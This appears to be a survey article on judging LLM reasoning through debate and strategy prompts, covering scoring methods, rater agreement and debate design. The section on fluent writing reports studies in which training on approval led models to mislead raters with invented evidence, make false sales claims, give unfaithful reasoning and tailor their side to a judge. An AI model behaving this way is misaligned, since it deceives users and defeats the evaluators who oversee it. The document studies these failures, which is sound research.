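# Evaluating reasoning in language models through open-ended debate and strategy prompts

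## What open-ended tests of reasoning measure

Researchers mostly test the reasoning of large language models with questions whose answers they already know. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) points out that well-known reasoning benchmarks such as ARC and MMLU contain only tasks with one correct answer. But people also ask these models whether a policy is wise, what is wrong with an argument, or which of two plans to follow. In an open-ended argument task, the model answers this kind of question with an argument or a recommendation. There is no answer key, so a person or another language model (a "model judge") decides how good the reply is.

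A debate prompt tells the model to argue one side of a question, usually against an opponent over several turns. It might read: "Argue that the government should raise the minimum wage. An opponent will argue against you, and each side speaks three times." A strategy prompt calls for a plan or a choice between courses of action: "A river town can afford to raise its flood wall or to move the 200 houses behind it. Recommend one."

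A marker can grade "What is 17 × 24?" by checking that the answer is 408, without reading the working. The minimum wage question can't be marked this way, because economists dispute how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, and even if they agreed, voters would still disagree about how many lost jobs a raise for everyone else is worth. The prompt also tells the model which conclusion to argue for, so the conclusion isn't evidence of how well the model reasoned. The flood question may well have a better and a worse answer, but nobody can tell which is which at the time of marking. Even if the town raises the wall and no flood comes for twenty years, that doesn't prove the wall was the right choice.

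The problem goes back at least to Aristotle, whose examples of what public speakers argue about include whether to invade a neighbour's territory and whether to build a border wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that he thought such questions leave room for doubt and divided opinion, and do not allow precise knowledge.

### What counts as reasoning

These tests have no answer key, so judges need another standard. Here, good reasoning means that the premises are true and relevant, the steps support the conclusion, and the argument answers the strongest objections. This definition applies to the written argument, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it.

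Most of this standard comes from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives its usual criteria as acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Suppose a model recommends the flood wall. "The wall has never failed" is an unacceptable premise if the wall failed in 1987. "The mayor likes the wall" may be true but is irrelevant to flooding. "The wall is cheaper" is true and relevant but insufficient, because a cheap wall may not hold the river back.

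Informal logicians require premises to be "acceptable" rather than "true", partly because everyday arguments depend on uncertain facts and value judgements. But a language model can invent a statistic that most readers would accept, so truth is the better standard for any fact a judge can check.

Blair's *The Relationships Among Logic, Dialectic And Rhetoric* (2002) gives two reasons why an argument should have to answer objections. An opponent with unanswered objections will probably stay unconvinced. And a person is fully justified in believing a conclusion only if they can deal with the reasonable objections to it, including those that nobody in the room has raised. Blair's example is the ban on killing whales. Refuting Japan and Norway requires answering only those two governments' arguments, but deciding whether the ban should continue requires looking for other arguments too. Giving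 good advice likewise requires considering more objections than beating an opponent in a debate does.

The substance of a text is what it claims, and whether those claims are true and relevant and support its conclusion. Style is how the text presents them, through fluency, tone, confidence, length and layout. Persuasiveness is how far a text convinces its readers, whether or not it is right, and it depends on both style and substance.

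### Logic, dialectic and rhetoric

Philosophers have long distinguished three ways to examine an argument. Logic concerns whether the premises justify the conclusion. Dialectic concerns the exchange between the arguers, especially whether each has answered the other's objections. Rhetoric concerns what persuades the audience. Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see what could be persuasive in any given case.

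Cohen (2001), in *Evaluating arguments and making meta-arguments*, treats cogency (having acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises), responsiveness to objections, and winning as separate axes. An argument can succeed or fail on each, which makes eight combinations. For example, an argument can win without being cogent or answering objections, or lose despite doing both. Cohen often blames the audience for such results, but not always. A sensible listener will reject a "proof" that 1 = 0 even without being able to find the mistake. Judges of open-ended tasks rarely see a conclusion so absurd that the argument must contain a flaw. "Raise the minimum wage" is not absurd, so a judge's failure to find a flaw in the argument for it is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

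Blair thinks Cohen separates the axes too cleanly. A claim lacks adequate support while a legitimate objection to it stands, and a reply with bad logic does not answer an objection, so logic and dialectic depend on each other. Persuasiveness, however, neither guarantees good logic nor follows from it. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony wins over the crowd by keeping its attention on Caesar's generosity until it forgets his ambition. A thorough and correct argument can bore its audience or make it suspicious. Blair thinks experiments must settle whether stronger arguments tend to persuade more. A test that counts votes measures reasoning only to the extent that stronger arguments win more votes.

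An arguer's proper aim also depends on their role. Blair accepts that a defence lawyer should put persuasion first and has no duty to volunteer the weak points of the client's case. Jurors should decide by logic and dialectic, and need to recognise rhetoric mainly so that it does not sway them. A debate prompt gives the model a role like the lawyer's and the judge a role like the juror's.

### The argument-quality taxonomy

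Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, turned this old distinction into a taxonomy that raters can use to score arguments. It has 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions and eleven sub-dimensions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes the taxonomy as the most commonly adopted in the field.

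| Main dimension | An argument scores high when | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion | local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | it persuades the target audience | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

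"Local" refers to the premises of a single argument and "global" to the wider discussion. A text has global sufficiency if it rebuts the counter-arguments one could anticipate, so reasoning in the sense above is roughly cogency plus global sufficiency. Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the dimensions with the argument that the death penalty violates an inalienable right to life, which everyone has, even murderers. The logic seems sound and the language is clear, but a reader who rejects the premise about murderers won't be persuaded, and another may doubt that this is the most relevant argument in the debate.

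Three of the researchers then scored 320 short texts from debate websites on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three agreed that 304 of the texts contained an argument. Of these, 231 got a majority score of 1 for global sufficiency and only one got a 3, because hardly any of the writers rebutted anything.

Scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though raters had separate written definitions of logical strength and persuasive power. Good logic may persuade, or a general impression of the text may have influenced every score. The correlation doesn't establish which explanation is right, and Wachsmuth and colleagues leave cause and effect to later work. Cogency correlated less with clarity (0.41) and emotional appeal (0.27), so the raters did separate some qualities.

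Raters who aren't given such definitions seem to reward rhetoric. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a comparison on 100 arguments in which practical ratings of overall quality tracked effectiveness more closely than any other dimension. A judge told only to "pick the better argument" may therefore pick the more convincing one.

### Three ways of scoring

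Early users of model judges often asked a strong model to rate a reply or name a winner, with little further instruction. According to *AsymmetryZero* (2026), researchers have since moved towards designed protocols. Most of these use pairwise preferences, rubric scores, comparison with something checkable, or a mixture of these.

In a pairwise preference test, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) give the usual reason for this method in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, which is that choosing between two texts is easier and more consistent than scoring one. The drawback is that a choice only ranks the replies, and both may be terrible.

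To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each competitor i a strength θi and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj)

Dividing the chance that i wins by the chance that j wins gives e^(θi − θj), so the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. If one model wins three of four comparisons against another, the odds are 3 to 1 and the implied gap is ln 3, about 1.10. Gaps add, so if A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, A leads C by 2.20. The formula then predicts that A beats C nine times in ten, even if the two were never compared. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so only the gaps are meaningful.

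Bradley-Terry ratings look more precise than the evidence behind them. If two competitors are equally strong, a given one will still win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time by luck alone. A competitor that wins every comparison gets an infinite rating unless the researcher adds a correction. A single rating per competitor also can't represent cases where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. In debates, one side of the question may be easier to argue, so evaluators use a side swap, running the same debate again with the sides exchanged. The ratings also depend on what the judges reward, so if judges reward confidence, the models are ranked by confidence.

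**Rubric scores.** A rubric is a set of written criteria that define each score on each dimension. Unlike a simple preference for one reply over another, rubric scores can show where a reply fails, for example if it has good premises but doesn't answer the obvious objection. However, raters use the scale differently. One of Wachsmuth's three raters scored an argument for banning plastic water bottles a point lower than the other two did on several dimensions, and for effectiveness the three gave it 1, 2 and 3.

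*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences. Practising attorneys, some of them at major US law firms, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements on 30 real legal tasks. Pairwise judgements reached 0.669 on the study's win-rate measure, rubric scores reached 0.542, and the pairwise work took less than half the time. This is decent evidence for asking experts to compare replies, at least in law, but it does not help a researcher who needs to know why a reply lost.

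Some measures compare a model's output with something checkable. In a minimum-wage debate, which has no answer key, a judge can still check whether a study the model cites exists and reports the figure quoted. Researchers can also build a debate around a question whose answer they know and the judge does not, or compare a model's ratings of critiques with experts' ratings. Persuasive writing affects these checks the least, but they cover only part of what makes an argument good, and expert ratings are themselves opinions.

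### Rater agreement

Rater agreement is how closely the scores of independent judges match. The raw percentage of matches can make a test look more reliable than it is, because some matches happen by chance. In the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, at least two of the three raters gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension, but three people picking at random from three scores would do so 78% of the time. All three raters agreed in only 17% to 45% of cases, compared with 11% for random picks.

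Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. In a trial round with seven raters, alpha was 0.22 or lower on every dimension. The researchers then discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. Three specialists who had helped write the definitions did the final ratings. Alpha for the pair that agreed most ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, and was 0.44 for cogency.

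Disagreement among experts limits how closely a model judge can match them. An expert's verdict combines a judgement that other experts share with a personal part that comes from strictness, values or a lapse of attention. A model can learn the shared judgement, but it cannot predict a particular expert's lapse. Suppose two experts pick the same winner in 70 of 100 pairs of arguments. A model that judges as well as a third such expert should match each of them in about 70 pairs, and counting the other 30 as failures would hold it to a standard that the experts do not meet. A model that captured the shared judgement perfectly could do somewhat better, because it would be free of the personal noise. But it can match only one expert in each of the 30 pairs where they split, so its average match with the two cannot exceed 85.

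This limit is often unknown. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 older open-weight models judge 13,952 pairs of arguments separately on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and compared the verdicts with those of crowd workers. The best model matched the human choice about 53% of the time on each dimension, while always choosing the first argument would have matched 46% to 48%. Only one person labelled each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree, and that figure might not be much higher than the best model's. They also report a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.49. But their random baseline has a kappa of 0.29 when it should be close to zero, so the plain percentages are safer to rely on.

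More raters would help with some of this, since averaging cancels out lapses and differences in strictness. But averaging does not settle disagreements that come from raters' experiences and values, which *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* treats as part of the task. For example, two careful raters who fully understand a minimum-wage argument may still disagree about it because they weigh lost jobs against higher pay differently, and the average of their scores describes neither rater's view.

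## Why fluent writing can hide weak reasoning

A judge of an open-ended argument has only the finished text to go on. When people reason badly, their writing often shows it, because they contradict themselves or become vague where the argument needs a fact. A language model can reason just as badly and still write a page with neither fault. This is partly because of how developers train models, an effect that several experiments have measured. It is less certain how often models recite familiar arguments that don't fit the case, or whether models' errors become more convincing as the models improve.

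### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then "post-train" it to give useful replies. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers use a model instead of people to compare the replies. Either way, the training rewards replies that the raters approve of. If the raters miss an error, a wrong answer scores as high as a right one, and it may score higher if they like how it is written.

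Post-training changes how models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, then compared continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Raters' tastes probably explain some of this. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training on preferences made replies longer, and length accounted for much of the measured improvement.

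A change in style does not necessarily hide weak reasoning. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They used tasks with answer keys so they could count the errors raters missed. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program.

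| Setting | Rise in human approval after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on chatbot users' votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, and raters noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

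In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the reward model never received the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The training also cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of examples the language model couldn't have worked out the answer either. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either.

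The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is better evidence about training with a reward model that cannot check the facts. Judges of open-ended arguments often cannot check them either.

Later work has found the same problem in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models in simulated shopping conversations, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The shopper wanted a particular feature. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the model was told that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. These are old models and a sales setting encourages exaggeration, but the effect is very large.

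A milder version occurred in ChatGPT. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

Training against a model judge can have the same result. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a key, and train on those verdicts. The answer format suppressed step-by-step working, which kept accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow. A panel of three other models from different developers also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to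 approve each one.

A short formula explains which models are at risk. Let a be the share of answers that are right, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers it rejects. Then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM

F cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the judge can overstate performance by up to 80 points, and in Zhou's experiment it did so by 73.5. When the models could reason step by step, they were right 76–88% of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 points, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors for the judge to miss. However, nobody knows the accuracy a for a debate about the minimum wage.

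*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides the closest evidence on tasks without an answer key. In it, a relatively weak model, trained for long enough, learned patterns that stronger judge models favored.

Style also spreads through training more easily than knowledge does. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs that taught small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader's knowledge of the right answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in eight of eight runs. Their explanation is that the form of an answer doesn't depend on the question, so the model can use it anywhere, whereas a fact about one question rarely helps with the next. They did not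 test arguments, but the same thing probably happens in debates, because a confident opening works on any topic.

### When persuasion and accuracy part

Plentiful evidence can make an argument look substantial, even though the evidence may be wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. The researchers measured agreement before and after, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

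The most persuasive prompt told the model to use facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it beat storytelling and appeals to moral values. But it made the models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

Selecting replies for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it at each turn to choose the one it rated highest from at least 12 candidates. Among the open models they had tuned themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

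The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, people changed their views more when a model made more claims, with no sign that inaccuracy added to the effect. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce facts runs short of true ones. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt, and fewer than ten with the other prompts.

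Persuasion and accuracy can conflict, rise together or change separately. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on examples of successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but left persuasion about the same. A measure of one is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of the other.

These participants reported their own opinions and heard no opponent, so the experiments don't measure how a debate judge would vote. An opponent might expose some of the false claims, but a judge who hears 25 claims in ten minutes can check very few of them. If the number of claims impresses the judge, a debater gains by adding more.

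### Arguments that did not produce the answer

A language model's training text contains the standard arguments on most public questions many times over, so the model can repeat them without checking that they fit the prompt. Suppose the flood prompt includes the detail that the only land available for the 200 houses is also on the flood plain. A model might still argue that moving people out of harm's way removes the risk for good. That is a reasonable argument for relocation in general, but it fails here because the new houses could flood too, and a judge who skims the prompt may not notice. It is hard to say how common this is, because a recited argument can also be a good one, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

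A model's stated reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that it is not what led the model to its answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a clear case when they repeated the original reading experiment with its bugs in place. In each run, the trained model gave one letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions, though it was still supposed to argue for each choice from the story. Its arguments cannot have decided its answers, because it would have given the same letter for almost any story. The bugs make this an extreme example, and it shows only that a model can give an argument specific to a story for an answer that had nothing to do with that story.

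Liang and colleagues found another gap, between the shopping model's beliefs and what it told the customer. They estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, the model's claims followed those beliefs less closely, although it did not seem more confused about the products. The sales pitch was therefore poor evidence of what the model "knew".

Expressions of doubt can be just as misleading. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts. Yue and Vance then trained it with a strict model judge that happened to reject eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" for the Roman Empire and for 98% of the other former states whose capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital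 for 94% of those it had refused. A judge who rewards a debater for admitting uncertainty may therefore be rewarding a habit from training.

### More plausible errors

If better models made the same kinds of mistakes less often, judging would get easier over time. But the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Consider this puzzle:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
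- Sally has a king.

About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally also holds a king. According to a psychological account called the erotetic theory of reasoning, people make this mistake because they treat the premises as a question with two possible answers, see that the king matches the first, and drop the second too early.

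Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should tempt people into a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. For each model they calculated

fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy / all wrong answers

Stronger models made about as many errors on these problems as weaker ones, and average accuracy was 41%. But the fallacy rate rose with model capability (rank correlation ρ = 0.36), so more of the stronger models' errors were ones that people make too.

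A correlation of 0.36 leaves room for many exceptions. The researchers measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the reply they prefer, so the measure may partly reflect style. However, the correlation was 0.49 when they instead used estimates of training compute, which were available for 19 of the models. The strongest models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also didn't show the wrong answers to readers. People probably find a mistake convincing if they would make it themselves, but this is an inference from the puzzle results.

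*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that reasoning can fail while the text stays orderly. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Every problem also had a second version containing a "red herring", a passage that looked relevant but did not change the answer. A separate model graded the replies against the worked solutions. The results below are for prompts that asked for an explanation.

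| Share of replies in which | Original problem | With the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| the final answer was correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| the written reasoning was correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| the answer followed from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Even if every correct answer in the last column followed from its reasoning, more than half of the wrong answers must have followed from theirs too. A judge who checked only whether each answer followed from its reasoning would have passed them. To catch the error, the judge would have to know enough economics to recognize that the extra passage was irrelevant.

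Akimitsu's results don't show that errors become more plausible as models improve. On the original problems, models that reason before answering were right 66.5% of the time, and models with no reasoning mode 44.3%. Adding a red herring lowered their accuracy by 11.4 and 13.9 points respectively, and the difference between those drops could easily be chance. The evidence for "more confident" in the title is also weak. On average, the models rated the problems with red herrings 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, which chance could also explain (p = 0.07).

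### What readers infer from fluency

Polished writing can make errors more harmful because it sways readers. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency", and have found that people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read or familiar. People also tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers from language models because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. Language models used as judges have their own biases.

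These habits are reasonable because clear writing often goes with clear thought. A writer who explains that a flood wall protects the town only up to a certain river level must have realised that the level matters. Someone who hasn't thought the problem through will often leave the point out or muddle it. Judges rarely have time to check everything, so it makes sense for them to give some weight to how well an argument is written.

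Some evidence links clearer or fuller writing to better reasoning. In the argument ratings by Wachsmuth and colleagues, clearer texts tended to score higher for cogency. In Akimitsu's experiment, asking for a full explanation raised the share of correct answers by about six percentage points. One of the model judges used by Yue and Vance led Llama to reply in full sentences, at twice the previous length. On one set of questions, Llama then correctly answered a third of those it had previously got wrong.

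Style is therefore a weak signal of good reasoning, and how useful it is depends on how hard that style is to produce without the reasoning. When only people who had thought carefully could write an orderly argument, such an argument was decent evidence of careful thought. Training for approval makes orderly arguments easy to produce, so they become weaker evidence. A rough calculation from Zhou's figures shows how far this can go. Before training, about 28% of the answers that the judge accepted were right, compared with 21% of all answers, so the judge's approval was some evidence that an answer was right. After training, the figures were about 21% and 20%.

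## How debate tests are run and scored

A debate test adds a second model that is told to attack the first model's argument. This should help a judge who can't check everything, provided the second model finds the real mistakes. But who wins can also depend on which question is picked, which side each model argues, who speaks last, who judges and how the verdicts are turned into a ranking.

### The motion

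The motion is the statement or question that the debaters argue about. A usable motion gives both sides something to say, though few motions do so equally. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so most verdicts depended on the motion rather than the debaters. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge already had an opinion, but one side may simply have had the better case.

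Familiar motions let a model recite standard arguments. Adding unusual details to the motion makes this harder, but the result then depends more on whether the judge notices those details. A technical motion also tests subject knowledge, so a model may lose a debate on drug pricing because it knows little about patents.

### Sides and side swaps

Most tests assign the sides, because a model that chose its own could gain an advantage by picking the easier one. Carro and colleagues let models choose after describing a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own. The models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge would like, but rarely did so without the description. Letting a model choose its side can therefore test how well it recognizes what its audience wants to hear.

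Even when sides are assigned, one may be easier to argue. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the judge gives 80% of debates on the minimum wage to whoever argues for raising it. If A always argues for raising it, A wins 80% of the time and looks far stronger than B only because of its side. If the models instead argue each side equally often, A wins 80% of the debates on one side and 20% on the other, and its 50% average correctly reflects that the models are equally good.

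Swapping sides is less accurate when the models differ in skill. Suppose A would win two debates in three on an even motion, giving it odds of 2 to 1. On the easy side, the motion's odds of 4 to 1 raise A's odds to 8 to 1, and it wins 89% of the time. On the hard side, A's odds fall to 1 to 2, and it wins 33%. The average is 61%, so the swap identifies the better debater but understates its lead. If one side always wins, every swapped pair ends in a split and the test cannot distinguish the models. A rating formula can include a separate term for how much each motion favours one side, but it still needs some debates that the disfavoured side wins.

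Real results can come close to that extreme. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, compared nine models on 25 topics. Each pair debated every topic twice with the roles exchanged, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. Their results include debates between two copies of the same model. If the judge had tossed a coin, one copy would have won both debates on half the topics, but this happened on fewer than a tenth. Unless the judge declared many draws, the verdicts must have depended mostly on the side or the speaking order. Exchanging the roles changed both at once, so it is impossible to tell which from these results.

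The swap kept this bias out of the ranking, but it also excluded most of the data. GPT-3.5 beat Mixtral-8x7B on three topics and lost none, and the other 22 topics were undecided.

Swapping sides also can't remove a bias tied to the debater. For example, a judge who likes confident prose will favour the more confident model whichever side it argues.

### Opening, rebuttal and closing

In the debates run by Moniri and colleagues, one model opens with its case, the other answers and adds its own, and they continue for four rounds until the second model closes. The opening shows whether a model can produce a case, though it may have memorised that case. Rebuttals are more revealing because the model has to respond to its opponent's latest arguments. The closing speech shows which points the model prioritises, but its opponent can't challenge any false claims in it.

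Carro and colleagues measured the advantage of speaking last. In their sequential debates, each model spoke three times, for about 200 words, and the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest speech before replying. The second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings. They also ran simultaneous debates, in which both models write each round without seeing the other's new speech. The evaluator can then show the judge the speeches in either order and average the verdicts, but the models can't rebut a speech until the next round.

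The second speaker doesn't always benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates where the researchers had not tried to bias the judges, the figures were 75% and 32%, though from a sample of only 72. Carro and colleagues found the opposite direction, but they used different judges and formats, so it is hard to say why the results differ. An evaluator therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed bonus for speaking last. In a sequential debate, separating the effect of side from the effect of order takes four debates per motion and pair of models, with each model arguing each side once as first speaker and once as second.

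A word limit matters too. Without one, a model can make more claims than its opponent has room to answer.

### Verdict and rating

The judge usually reads the whole transcript and names a winner. Another method, common in Oxford-style debates, is to poll the audience before and after and see which side gained support. These two measures are not fully independent. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, with five raters for each debate. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it.

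Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark, published on GitHub, runs each matchup with the sides swapped to offset motions that favor one side. It uses a panel of three models as judges to limit the effect of any single judge's quirks. It then computes Bradley-Terry ratings from the results. These ratings account for the strength of each opponent, so a model doesn't gain much by beating weak ones.

How much a panel helps depends on whether its judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges picks the better debater 70% of the time. The majority is right 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% if they always err together, in which case the two extra judges add expense without improving accuracy. Neither the swap nor the rating formula can correct an error that the whole panel shares, and such an error doesn't make the ratings look any less precise.

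### Debates built from exam questions

Evaluators can also build debates from questions that have an answer key. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and removed the wrong options. One model, "Pro", received the official answer and defended it. The other, "Con", was told that the official answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the question and the debate but was not told which answer was official. From the second round on, it could pick a winner or ask for another round. Pro won if the judge had not decided after five rounds.

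Each of 11 models met every other on all 50 questions in both roles, which makes 5,500 debates and 1,000 for each model.

| Model | Accuracy when answering alone | Debates won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
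| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

These models are old now, but the comparison is still useful. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.89, so models that answered more questions correctly generally ranked higher in debate. One exception is Mixtral 8×7B, which won slightly more debates than the larger Mixtral model despite answering far fewer questions correctly. There were only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points, and small differences in accuracy mean little.

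Cao and Zhao also tested whether memorising answers helps a model win debates. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. The trained model then won 46% of its debates against the original version and 16% against DeepSeek V3, down from 17% before training. They take this as evidence that debate separates understanding from recall. The test does resist this kind of cheating, but partly because Pro is given the official answer anyway, so having memorised it adds little, and Con has to argue against it. Llama's success rate as Con against DeepSeek V3 fell from 12% to 6% after training, a difference of three debates.

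Another result is harder to reconcile with Cao and Zhao's view that rhetoric loses its force on difficult questions. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the time. Cao and Zhao cite this as a sign that the test picks out the more competent model, and the test probably does. But the result also means that the judge preferred the answer marked wrong in about 45 of the 50 debates. Some official answers may be mistaken, and Mistral may have defended right answers with bad arguments, which a judge of arguments should penalise. Even so, these verdicts would usually have misled anyone who used them to find the right answer.

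The rankings were also very consistent. If model A beat B and B beat C, A nearly always beat C, with one marginal exception in the combined results. Testers can therefore rank a new model after it debates a few well-chosen opponents. But this consistency doesn't show that the judge rewards reasoning. A judge who always picked the longer speech would produce an equally consistent ranking if some models reliably wrote more.

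Cao and Zhao preferred the TrueSkill rating system to Bradley-Terry, partly because adding one new model moved DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry rating from 1963 to 1981. This is a weak objection, because the rise matters only if the other ratings didn't rise by a similar amount.

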